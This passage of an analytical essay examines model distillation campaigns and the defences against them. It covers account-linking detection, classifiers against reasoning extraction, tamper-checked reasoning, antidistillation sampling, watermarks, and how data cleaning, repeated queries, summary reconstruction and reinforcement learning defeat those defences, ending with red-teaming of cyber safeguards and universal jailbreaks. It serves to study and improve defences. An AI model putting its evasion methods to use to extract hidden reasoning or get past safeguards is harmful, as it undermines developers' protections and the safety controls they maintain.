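where $q$ is the student's probability distribution over answers. If the teacher supplies $r$, its only contribution is a number, and none of its text need enter the student's training data. Simple arithmetic needs no sophisticated grader, but CNAS gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge whether every feature still works. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, some of which were grading tasks, could therefore have mattered more than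 their volume suggests.

CNAS has a better argument, based on incentives. These are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and they would be very unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it did not help. This is a good reason to think distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot. Answers from a shared subscription cost little compared with a training run, so even a modest improvement could justify collecting them.

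Some evidence also comes from inside China. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. CNAS says that China's industry for expert-written training data is underdeveloped, so its AI companies may be getting such data from American models. Epoch AI measured some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on particular benchmarks.

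This is consistent with Helen Toner's view that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. CNAS concedes that nobody outside these companies can measure the contribution directly. A researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

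Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern, since coding ability may be easier to extract. But the same pattern could appear if a company with limited computing power concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

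The accusers also have an interest in how people answer this question, since Anthropic and OpenAI both support export controls on advanced chips. Rapid progress by Chinese companies might suggest that the controls don't work, but Anthropic argues that this progress depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models. The exchange counts don't establish whether this is true.

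CNAS thinks policymakers should act without waiting for complete information. This is reasonable for inexpensive measures, such as sharing information about fraudulent accounts. The case for more expensive measures depends more on how large the effect is.

### Whether distilled models lack safeguards

The safety argument against distillation depends on the student lacking the teacher's safeguards. In February, Anthropic called distilled models "unlikely to retain" them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) makes a stronger claim about coding, that distilled models keep strong abilities but learn little or none of the teacher's safety training. It gives no test results. By October, Anthropic was pointing to models that companies had released.

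The most specific example is GLM-5.3, an openly available model from Zhipu, a company accused of distilling cyber capabilities. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to produce attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞. This result doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of Zhipu's own work, and it measures what the model can do rather than what it refuses to do.

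A better test would compare how often a distilled model and a similar model trained without a teacher refuse dangerous requests. If the two refused equally rarely, the lack of safeguards would reflect the developer's priorities more than the training method. Anthropic's account gives some reason to expect this result. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects. A company that can train a model to avoid politics could presumably also train it to avoid biological weapons.

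Even then, the safety concern would remain. If a company takes less care over safeguards than the developer it copies from, anything that speeds up its work makes a capable model without safeguards available sooner.

### Finding accounts that work together

In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, the average account had about 700 exchanges. A busy programmer with a coding agent could easily have as many. On the two peak days in OpenAI's July case, the average user made about four attempts. A cap on each account's usage would have stopped very little of this traffic, so a provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same campaign.

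A little probability shows why this helps. Let $D$ mean that a group of requests $r_1, \dots, r_n$ belongs to a distillation campaign. If the requests were independent, the odds of $D$ after seeing them would be

$$\frac{P(D \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(\text{not } D \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{P(r_k \mid D)}{P(r_k \mid \text{not } D)}$$

A single request may be only 1.1 times as likely to be sent by a distiller as by an ordinary customer. Four such requests from one account multiply the odds that a distiller is behind them by about 1.5, which is almost no evidence. Four from each of fifty linked accounts, 200 in total, multiply the odds by about 190 million.

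Real requests are not independent, so the true gain is far smaller. An honest company's app may also send thousands of nearly identical prompts on behalf of different customers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common distillation method has benign uses, including grading answers and generating synthetic data. Similar prompts are therefore rarely enough to identify distillation, so providers also look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method, related network addresses or synchronised timing.

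Anthropic uses classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting, which recognises typical patterns of activity, to find groups of accounts used for distillation. OpenAI looks for connections among requests and among accounts, then acts against the whole group together. It acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply over the summer, 日本時事新聞 reports. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to 杨.

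These numbers are hard to interpret, because more bans could reflect better detection or more distillers. Accounts are also easy to replace. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so even when OpenAI bans tens of thousands of accounts in a week, it might remove only one or two networks of that size. The network mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect and meant that banning the whole network would also cut off those customers.

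Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most often. Since November 20, OpenAI has required prior approval for anyone who resells direct access to its models, but not for companies that build a model into their own app. Its new usage policies also prohibit using its models to generate, grade or select training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf, so an intermediary can no longer defend itself by saying it trains no models.

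Distillers can also spread their requests over several platforms. When customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon promises not to share their prompts and answers with the model's developer. CNAS points out that Anthropic may therefore see little or none of this traffic. Amazon can see it but has less reason to check it for distillation, since its business doesn't depend on Claude staying ahead of other models. Anthropic's rule of keeping 30 days of traffic on its strongest models, including traffic through other companies' platforms, should narrow this gap.

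Aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface, are further removed from the developer. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. The agencies also report that distillers use software that automatically switches to another route when one is blocked.

Companies can share information about distillation campaigns so that when one finds a suspicious group of accounts, the others can check whether the same people are using their services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this through the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic also passes technical indicators to cloud providers and the authorities. But CNAS notes that legal constraints and privacy obligations limit the sharing of live signals. Late warnings still help identify who ran a campaign but are much less useful for stopping it.

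Some proposals target the companies doing the distillation instead of their accounts. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April would direct the US government to identify and punish foreign distillers, and OpenAI supports legislation of this kind. Sanctions would be harder for a company to escape than account bans, because it can replace banned accounts overnight. But penalties would depend on attributing the distillation to a particular company, and for now the companies making the accusations hold most of the evidence.

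### Protecting the reasoning itself

Banning an account doesn't recover the data a distiller has already collected, so developers have also tried to protect the most valuable part of the output in ways that don't depend on identifying the account. Before these defences, determined users could sometimes recover reasoning that a provider meant to hide.

Anthropic's October defences include a two-stage classifier for attempts to extract reasoning. It has the same general structure as the company's newer jailbreak classifiers, with a low-compute check followed by a thorough one. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* calls this structure a cascade.

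Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning should be easier to classify than distillation as a whole. A distiller's request for careful data analysis looks like anyone else's, but few ordinary users need a word-for-word copy of the hidden reasoning. Requests for an explanation are harder to classify because students and programmers make them all the time. OpenAI uses attacks that succeeded in the past to train its models to refuse extraction attempts while still giving ordinary explanations of their answers.

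OpenAI adds a classifier that checks the input and another that checks the output. The output classifier also checks the arguments a model passes to outside tools, as O’Shei notes, because the reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

These layers combine differently from the stages of a cascade, which must both flag an attack to block it. Any one of OpenAI's layers can stop an attack by itself. If three layers each missed 15% of attacks, and their failures were unrelated, only

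$$0.15 \times 0.15 \times 0.15 \approx 0.0034$$

or about 0.3% of attacks would get past all three. In practice, an attack designed to look innocent to one layer may look innocent to the others too, and the combined miss rate is then higher. False alarms also add up, because each layer can block a legitimate request on its own.

Agents create another problem because many applications store the conversation on the customer's side and send it back to the provider at every step. They also send back the model's earlier reasoning, in a form the customer can't read, so that the model can continue where it left off. Anthropic protects this reasoning with a safeguard called preserved thinking, which checks that the reasoning blocks and the context before them have come back unaltered. It also limits the reuse of reasoning across models and organisations.

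A standard way to build such a check is a message authentication code. The provider uses a secret key $k$ to compute a short tag:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{context},\ \text{reasoning},\ \text{model},\ \text{organisation})$$

When the reasoning comes back, the provider computes the tag again. If anyone has changed even one character, the tags won't match, and nobody can feasibly forge a new tag without the key. Anthropic's implementation may differ, but an attacker gains nothing by rewording a request to get past this kind of check, because unlike a classifier, it doesn't depend on judging intent.

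The disadvantage is that this defence can't distinguish legitimate changes from attacks. A developer who shortens an old message to save money alters the context just as an attacker might. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 similarly ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if an earlier message changes, so some legitimate developers have had to redesign their applications.

None of these measures changes the visible answer or any summary of the reasoning, so a distiller can still train on both. In February Anthropic also said it was working on making its outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers, but it gave no details.

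### Tests against simulated attackers

OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models attack them. The attackers had only the information available to an outside user and adjusted their approach based on the replies they got. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
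| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first rate fell by a factor of 270 and the second by a factor of about 25. An advantage of a test like this is that the tester knows how many attacks took place and which worked. But OpenAI changed the model as well as the defences, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

More seriously, OpenAI did not publish the false positive rate with these results, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from a stricter threshold.

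### What the 90 to 99% reduction measures

In October Anthropic reported its main figure, early evidence from live traffic that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a more precise version in which the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The reduction therefore applies to extracted reasoning, which is only part of the data a distiller might collect.

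Distillers could also still extract ten times as much at the low end of the range as at the high end. If they used to extract ten million reasoning tokens a day, a 90% reduction would leave them with one million and a 99% reduction with 100,000.

Measuring extraction on a live service requires detecting it. Let $E_0$ and $E_1$ be the true amounts before and after the change, and let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the fractions that the provider detects. The reduction it measures is

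$$1 - \frac{d_1 E_1}{d_0 E_0}$$

This equals the true reduction only if $d_0 = d_1$. Suppose extraction falls by half, but the remaining distillers are the ones who hide best, so detection drops from 80% to 16%. The provider would measure a 90% reduction. Anthropic may have corrected for this, and there's no sign that the bias is anywhere near that large. But defences tend to remove the distillers who are easiest to detect first, which pushes the estimate upwards.

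The figure also covers only Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞. A distiller who finds Claude's reasoning harder to extract can turn to Gemini or GPT, or to Claude on another company's cloud. The US agencies report that distillers already target several developers' models and try to take the best capabilities of each. Part of the fall on Anthropic's platform could therefore reflect distillation that moved to other services.

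It also does not measure how much worse rival models became. Extra training data usually brings diminishing returns, so a student that loses most of the data may lose a much smaller share of its ability. If a student's error rate were proportional to $n^{-0.1}$, where $n$ is the amount of data (the exponent is only an illustration), cutting the data by 90% would raise the error rate by 26%, and cutting it by 99% would raise it by 58%. Distillers also keep what they extracted before October. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has built those gains into an open model, others can freely distil from that model instead of the American original.

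Some kinds of distillation don't need hidden reasoning. A distiller can use Claude's grades, as DeepSeek did, or its ordinary answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes another method, in which a discriminator model learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains until the discriminator no longer can. A student trained on visible replies can also get some help from reasoning that another model reconstructs. A 99% reduction in extracted reasoning would not prevent any of these methods, although they are probably less efficient.

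#### False positives and bans

Anthropic reports that the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. This low false positive rate makes the reduction in extraction more convincing, because it means Anthropic did not achieve it by blocking customers indiscriminately. The rate is comparable to that of Anthropic's newer jailbreak classifiers, which refuse 0.05% of harmless queries.

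Even a low average rate of wrongly blocked requests can affect many tasks, and some customers more than others. Agents may send hundreds of requests to finish one task. If exactly 0.1% of requests were wrongly blocked at random, a task with 300 requests would have a 26% chance of including at least one such error. The errors probably aren't random, so most customers may never see one, while someone whose work involves studying how models reason may see many.

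Anthropic also reports that it often bans distillers' accounts within two hours. How much this helps depends on how quickly each account sends requests. At ten requests a minute, an account can make 1,200 exchanges in two hours, more than the average account made in total during the campaigns reported in February. A distiller who expects a quick ban could open more accounts and use each one briefly, but each new account costs money and must pass identity checks, and a fast account is easier to notice. The two-hour figure also doesn't show how long the other accounts last, and those may belong to the most careful distillers.

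#### The comparison with bioweapons safeguards

杨 reports that Anthropic considers the new system roughly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. This is a strong claim, since biological weapons are among the risks Anthropic guards against most heavily. But equally robust safeguards can give very different protection, because the attackers need different things.

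A distiller needs thousands of reasoning traces or more, whereas someone trying to build a weapon might need only a few dangerous answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, and the expected number of successes is $np$. With $p = 0.2\%$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the chance of at least one success is about 86%, but the expected number is only 2. The weapon builder would probably get an answer, but the distiller would have far too little to train on. The distiller would also have to pay for nearly a thousand failed requests, because Anthropic charges for requests it blocks.

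The calculation changes if attempts aren't independent. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every request, can automate it and collect traces at full speed until the provider notices. Distillation would then do more damage in a short time than usual, and quick bans would matter more than the success rate of an average attack.

Persistent, sophisticated attackers are the most likely to find a way around new defences, but early figures provide little information about them because they had only a short time to respond to Anthropic's changes before it published its estimate. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new model within a day, and OpenAI has described Chinese distillation as a "maturing ecosystem" whose methods change in response to new defences. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and retry them all whenever they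 update their safeguards. This would show whether an old method has started working again, but someone still needs to keep attacking the system to find new ones.

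## Experiments on making outputs less useful to a student model

Researchers test whether a defence makes outputs less useful for distillation by training two copies of the same student model, one on ordinary outputs and the other on protected ones, and comparing their scores. Most of these experiments use small models and mathematics problems. Anthropic has run one that more closely resembles a real distillation campaign, using a pretrained Claude model as the student and testing it on software engineering.

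### Replacing the reasoning with a summary

Anthropic's student model solved 80.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% when trained on summaries of that reasoning. The difference of 43 problems is too large to be due to chance.

It is harder to say what share of the benefit the summaries withheld. If the model scored $b$ before this training, the share is

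$$\frac{80.4-71.8}{80.4-b} = \frac{8.6}{80.4-b}$$

Summarising would have prevented 83% of the gain if $b$ were 70, but only 21% if $b$ were 40. Computing the real share requires $b$, which can't be derived from the two scores. A pretrained model has only learned to predict text and is usually a poor software agent until it is trained on examples, so both $b$ and the share may well be low.

The student trained on summaries was still a strong programmer. A company competing at the frontier would care about the 8.6-point loss, but someone who wanted a capable model without safeguards might not.

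Anthropic's August risk report described similar tests, in which the company fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its live service. According to a security blogger's account of the report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), the defences clearly reduced the models' gains on coding and cyber tasks, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the distiller collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and training on them produces a real improvement on such tasks.

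One defence was the familiar summary of the reasoning trace. The other covers the remarks an agent writes between tool calls, which often explain what it is about to do and why. Hiding the formal reasoning trace achieves less if the agent repeats the main points in these remarks, so Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rewrites any remark of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

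*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) gives an independent comparison. The researchers trained a student model to carry out tasks on websites, using several versions of the same material from a teacher whose reasoning came in blocks of about 1,000 characters. They tested the student on WebArena, a benchmark of such tasks.

| Reasoning in the training data | Student's success rate |
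|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Each block cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Each block cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |

Removing the reasoning lowered the student's score by 7.9 points. This is close to the loss in Anthropic's test, but the tasks and models differ too much for the similarity to be meaningful.

Cutting the reasoning short harmed the student more than removing it did, perhaps because the student learned to stop mid-thought. This extra protection works only if the distiller trains on the damaged reasoning. A distiller who notices the damage can delete the reasoning and get the student back to 33.6%.

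### Antidistillation sampling

Summarizing the trace takes information away from every reader. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the whole trace visible and instead change which words the teacher chooses. They wanted the words to remain likely under the teacher's normal probabilities, so that users get a sensible answer, but they also wanted a student trained on those words to do worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics, than one trained on normal output.

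The defender doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it uses a model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let $\phi$ be the proxy's weights, $q_\phi(v)$ the probability it gives to token $v$ as the next token, and $\ell(\phi)$ its loss on the task, which is high when it does badly. If the proxy takes one small training step towards predicting $v$, its weights become

$$\phi_v = \phi + \eta\,\nabla \log q_\phi(v)$$

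where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The effect on the task is

$$\Delta(v) = \ell(\phi_v) - \ell(\phi)$$

If $\Delta(v)$ is positive, learning from $v$ makes the proxy worse at mathematics. The defender would like the teacher to use such tokens more often and to avoid tokens with a negative $\Delta(v)$, which would help a student. The teacher therefore draws its next token from adjusted probabilities:

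$$\tilde p(v) \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(v) + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\Big)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the teacher's normal probability, $T$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher behaves normally.

In an invented example at temperature 1, the teacher gives 60% to "so", 30% to "then" and 10% to everything else. If the added term is 1 for "then" and 0 for the rest, the probabilities become about 40%, 54% and 7%. The sentence still works, but the more harmful word is now the most likely. A token that started at 0.01% would need an added term of 8.7 to become as likely as "so". The defence therefore has most influence where the teacher already gave several tokens similar probabilities, and least where only one token makes sense, such as the next digit of a sum.

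Calculating $\Delta(v)$ directly would be hopeless. A vocabulary may contain 150,000 tokens, and each would need its own training step and a full test of the proxy, all before the teacher could write one word. Savani and colleagues avoid this with two pieces of calculus. For a very small step,

$$\frac{\Delta(v)}{\eta} \to \nabla \ell(\phi)\cdot\nabla \log q_\phi(v)$$

The first factor, $g = \nabla\ell(\phi)$, is the direction in which the proxy gets worse at the task fastest. It doesn't depend on the token, so the defender can calculate it once and store it. The dot product also has a second meaning. It is the rate at which $\log q_\phi(v)$ changes as the proxy's weights move in the direction $g$, so

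$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log q_{\phi+\epsilon g}(v) - \log q_\phi(v)}{\epsilon}$$

is a good approximation when $\epsilon$ is small. The weights $\phi+\epsilon g$ belong to a slightly damaged copy of the proxy. A token gets a bonus if the damaged copy finds it more likely than the intact copy does. Running each copy once gives the answer for the whole vocabulary, so the defence costs two runs of a small model per token.

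That overhead is manageable, but a provider would incur it on every token of every protected answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) lists this recurring overhead among the method's drawbacks.

In the main experiment, the teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and the student had 3 billion each. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the defence worked on a student it had not been designed around. When the teacher's accuracy was 70%, students trained on its traces did worse than they would have without that training. Raising the temperature also makes the traces less useful, but the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student's performance dropped as much.

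The trade-off looks less favourable for customers. Libon and colleagues, who repeated the experiment on the GSM8K word problems, reported that this setting lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20 points and the student's by about 40%. A teacher whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% makes three times as many mistakes. No provider could sell such a model to all its customers, and one that used the setting only on suspected distillers would also give the less accurate answers to anyone it wrongly suspected.

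The traces also look odd. Savani and colleagues print an example from a setting with 82% teacher accuracy, where the working on a problem about a girl called Betty reads normally until the answer calls her "Stingy Betty" for no reason. In an example from the 71% setting, the teacher repeats the word "fiber", says its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, and then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* found traces that switched into another language after an English question, and argues that tests should measure fluency as well as accuracy. A customer who read the traces would often notice something wrong.

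### Changing the teacher or rewriting the trace

*DOGe* (2025), short for defensive output generation, avoids the extra computation at each token by fine-tuning the teacher's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The training rewards output that remains useful to people but harms a student model trained on it. It treats reasoning differently from other text, presumably so that the final answer stays intact. However, every user gets the altered output unless the provider keeps both versions of the layer and switches between them.

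Another option is to edit the teacher's reasoning trace after it is finished. This should reduce accuracy less, because the editor can leave the final answer unchanged. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes two earlier methods, one that instructs a language model to write reasoning that is less suitable for distillation, and one that replaces individual tokens to maximize a proxy model's error. According to Libon and colleagues, a method called PART removes self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait" from the reasoning.

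*Hiding in Plain Sight* changes only a few influential passages and leaves the rest of the trace coherent. It treats the problem as a game in which the distiller tries to spot the altered traces. This is a sensible response to the "fiber" problem, since a distiller can easily discard gibberish but may not notice one missing step. However, honest readers may not notice it either, and the influential step is the one a mathematician checking a proof needs most.

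### Watermarks

A watermark leaves a faint statistical pattern in the teacher's text so that the developer can later test whether another model learned from that text. It isn't meant to spoil the text as training data.

In a typical scheme, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as favoured at each position, and the teacher chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same habit. The developer then collects $n$ tokens from the suspect model and counts the favoured ones, $k$. An unrelated model should use them about half the time, and the number of standard deviations by which the suspect exceeds this is

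$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If the student uses favoured tokens 52% of the time, 1,000 tokens give $z \approx 1.3$, which is very weak evidence. With 100,000 tokens, $z$ is about 12.6, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer can therefore detect even a weak pattern if it can collect enough output from the suspect model.

With such evidence, accusations would depend less on the developers' own account records. But a positive result would not prove that a company ran a campaign, because Claude's answers are widely available on the web and a company that trained on public pages could pick up the pattern unintentionally. An outside expert would also need the secret key to check the claim.

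A watermark may also fail to carry over to the student. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail when someone rephrases the text. If a distiller has another model rewrite the teacher's traces, the student trains on that model's wording. A convincing test of a watermark would therefore need to train the student on rephrased data and check for the watermark after all the student's later training.

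### What data cleaning undoes

Experiments usually test a distiller that is easy to defend against, one that sends each prompt once and trains on every response without inspecting it. Libon and colleagues point out that *DOGe*, PART, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* and the original tests of antidistillation sampling all used this set-up. Companies that build language models, however, routinely clean their training data, whether or not they suspect tampering.

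Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against a series of distillers, each slightly more capable than the last, using the original models and 5,231 GSM8K problems. They chose five strengths of the defence at which the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy.

| What the distiller does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Trains on one answer per problem, exactly as received | At the stronger settings, it does worse than with no distillation |
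| Deletes repeated text first | It does better than with no distillation at every setting |
| Also sends at least twice as many queries, asking again where the answer was wrong | It recovers almost fully at the three weakest settings |
| Also fixes the first word of the teacher's answer | With enough queries, it recovers almost fully at all five settings |

A distiller can delete repeated text without extra queries or any knowledge of the defence. Cleaning worked better when another language model also removed the strange words. The student then lost about as much accuracy as the teacher, so the defence hurt the provider's customers about as much as the distiller. Discarding traces with wrong answers, probably the most obvious kind of cleaning, made little difference.

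An honest customer would need the extra queries too, so it seems fair to allow them to the distiller. If the teacher gets a problem right with probability $a$ each time, someone who keeps trying until it succeeds will send $1/a$ queries on average. That is 1.1 queries at 90% and 1.4 at 70%, though the true average is higher because a few hard problems take many attempts. Libon and colleagues propose giving the distiller the same allowance as an honest customer. A stronger defence then gives the distiller more queries, and at the stronger of the five settings this was enough for a nearly complete recovery.

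This argument works only if people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. They can do this in mathematics, and in programming when there are tests to run. For a legal opinion or a research plan, neither the customer nor the distiller would know when to ask again.

Fixing the first word of the teacher's answer raised the student's accuracy by about five points. As the "so" and "then" example suggests, the defence has most influence where the teacher gives several possible next words similar probabilities, and a definite opening makes this less common in the text that follows. DeepSeek's API lets customers write the start of an answer, but Anthropic removed the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defence could therefore work on one service and fail on another, so Libon and colleagues want every claim that a defence works to state the attacker's queries, prompts and type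 of access. They also want providers to repeat the tests whenever the API changes.

They warn that an overrated defence can be worse than none, because the provider may stop looking for a better one. That risk depends on how much the provider relies on the defence, and a weak measure used alongside account bans and classifiers does little harm. Still, providers already use methods of this kind. A leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API silently added fake tool definitions to some sessions.

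Cleaning may not defeat every method as easily as it defeats antidistillation sampling, which leaves junk text that a simple program can find and delete. A method that removes one important sentence from a trace leaves no junk to delete.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) offers a more general test. After seeing the protected outputs, its distiller gives more weight to the examples from which the student can learn most. In outline, the defender chooses a defence $d$ from those that keep the service useful, and the distiller then chooses its best response $a$. If $S(d,a)$ is the student's resulting ability, the defender's problem is

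$$\min_{d}\;\max_{a}\; S(d,a)$$

An experiment with a passive distiller measures $S(d,a_0)$ for one simple response $a_0$. This value cannot exceed the maximum over all responses, so the experiment can overestimate a defence's strength but cannot underestimate it. Libon and colleagues report that the defences in *The Distillation Game* did much worse against the adaptive student than passive tests suggested.

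*DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark that compares several defences, also used a passive distiller and states that its figures are upper limits on the protection these defences provide. It suggests that a better distiller could check answers with solvers or test cases, and repeat questions to work out which defence the provider is using.

### What further training undoes

Cleaning happens before the student learns from the teacher, but Javaheri and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, studied what happens afterwards. A company that has distilled a model usually continues with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek went through three rounds of fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning when it built R1. Javaheri and colleagues found no earlier study of distillation defences that tested the student after reinforcement learning, and they include Anthropic's August tests in that criticism.

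They first tested whether a distiller would have good reason to use both distillation and reinforcement learning. On the same mathematics questions, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model they tried, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either. Against a distiller who uses both, a defence can therefore remove at most the improvement that distillation adds to reinforcement learning alone.

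Distillation helps the later reinforcement learning stage because that stage needs some correct answers to reward. A common measure of whether the student can produce them is pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a student model solves a hard problem 10% of the time after training on normal traces and 2% of the time after training on poisoned ones. The poisoned student looks five times worse in an ordinary test. But over 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and the student trained on normal traces is almost certain to. Reinforcement learning can build on either student's successes, so the difference between them may not last.

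The experiment used a Qwen student model with half a billion parameters. Its teacher used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three settings harmed the students at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with one trained on normal traces, and they did better than a student that had skipped distillation. The damage lasted at the strongest setting, but that setting also made the teacher too inaccurate to be useful.

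The same paper has a result on summaries that is more worrying for current products. A small, weak model expanded summaries of a teacher's reasoning back into full working, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student trained on the result. The expanded version only has to be useful for training, even if it differs from what the teacher wrote. Immediately after distillation, this student did worse than one trained on the original traces, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the two harder mathematics benchmarks. The main comparison excludes the easier GSM8K benchmark, partly because training on expanded summaries sometimes made the student lose more of its earlier ability there.

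They then tried three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They had extracted the original reasoning of Claude and GPT through a weakness of the kind that Anthropic's preserved thinking guards against, and had reported the weakness to the companies. Using that reasoning for comparison, they again found that the two kinds of student ended up about equal. Google had already closed the weakness, so they could not make this comparison for Gemini.

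These results suggest that the 8.6-point gap in Anthropic's test might shrink if a rival expanded the summaries before training on them or followed that training with reinforcement learning. Expanding the summaries costs little compared with the reinforcement learning, which a serious competitor would pay for anyway.

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate reasoning. I would put it less strongly, because a rival frontier developer may care about a remaining gap that tests with a small student model on mathematics cannot show. They accept that summaries are worth keeping as a partial measure. Summaries make the distiller do some extra processing, and they can stop a model from leaking passwords and other secrets in its reasoning.

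### From small students to frontier models

Most student models in the published experiments on poisoning and reconstruction have 3 billion parameters or fewer. Javaheri and colleagues say that real campaigns probably train models orders of magnitude larger, but that they themselves lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on anything bigger. Their results still apply fairly directly to some real cases, since the US agencies have also documented distillation of smaller commercial models.

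For larger students, the error could be in either direction. A small student may reach the limit of its ability after reinforcement learning whatever it trained on before, which alone would make a gap disappear. A larger student has more room to benefit from the details that a summary omits. The tasks also matter, because a summary can mention nearly every step of a school mathematics solution but has to leave out most steps of several hours of programming.

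Reasoning summaries probably protect less against a large AI company than they appear to in a small experiment. The company can reconstruct the reasoning with a far better model than a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and it has much more computing power for reinforcement learning. Its student model also starts out stronger and needs fewer hints.

Antidistillation sampling also has a problem with scale, because it depends on the proxy resembling the student. In the original experiment, a 3-billion-parameter proxy could predict what would harm a student of the same size from another model family, but the experiment didn't show that the same proxy could do so for a student a hundred times larger. A larger proxy might work, but the provider would have to run it twice for every token.

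Anthropic's comparison avoids most of these doubts about scale because it used one of the company's own models and a demanding test. But a Claude student may learn more easily from Claude than a rival's model would, since student and teacher probably share much of their pretraining data. The scores could overstate what a rival would gain from either version of the reasoning, and the gap between the versions could be larger or smaller than 8.6 points.

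An honest customer and a distiller may ask for the same thing, and greater scale does not solve this basic problem. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a proof, where a researcher needs every step and so does a company that wants to train its model to prove theorems. They are therefore more hopeful about examining many related requests together.

They make an exception for subjects in which a provider is willing to withhold answers entirely. Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards reportedly kept a rival developer from using the model to improve its own model's hacking ability. Blocking those answers also inconvenienced legitimate security researchers, but it left the rival without any answers to clean or reconstruct.

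## Tests of how well the cyber and biology safeguards hold

Withholding dangerous answers works only if attackers can't write prompts that get past the classifier. Developers therefore pay people to attack their safeguards before criminals do, a practice called red-teaming. The tests of Fable 5 are the most detailed public example, and they cover its cyber safeguards much more thoroughly than its biology safeguards.

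### What the attackers were after

Anthropic is more concerned about universal jailbreaks, which let an attacker move from target to target without starting again, than about task-specific ones, which get the model to complete one cyber task.

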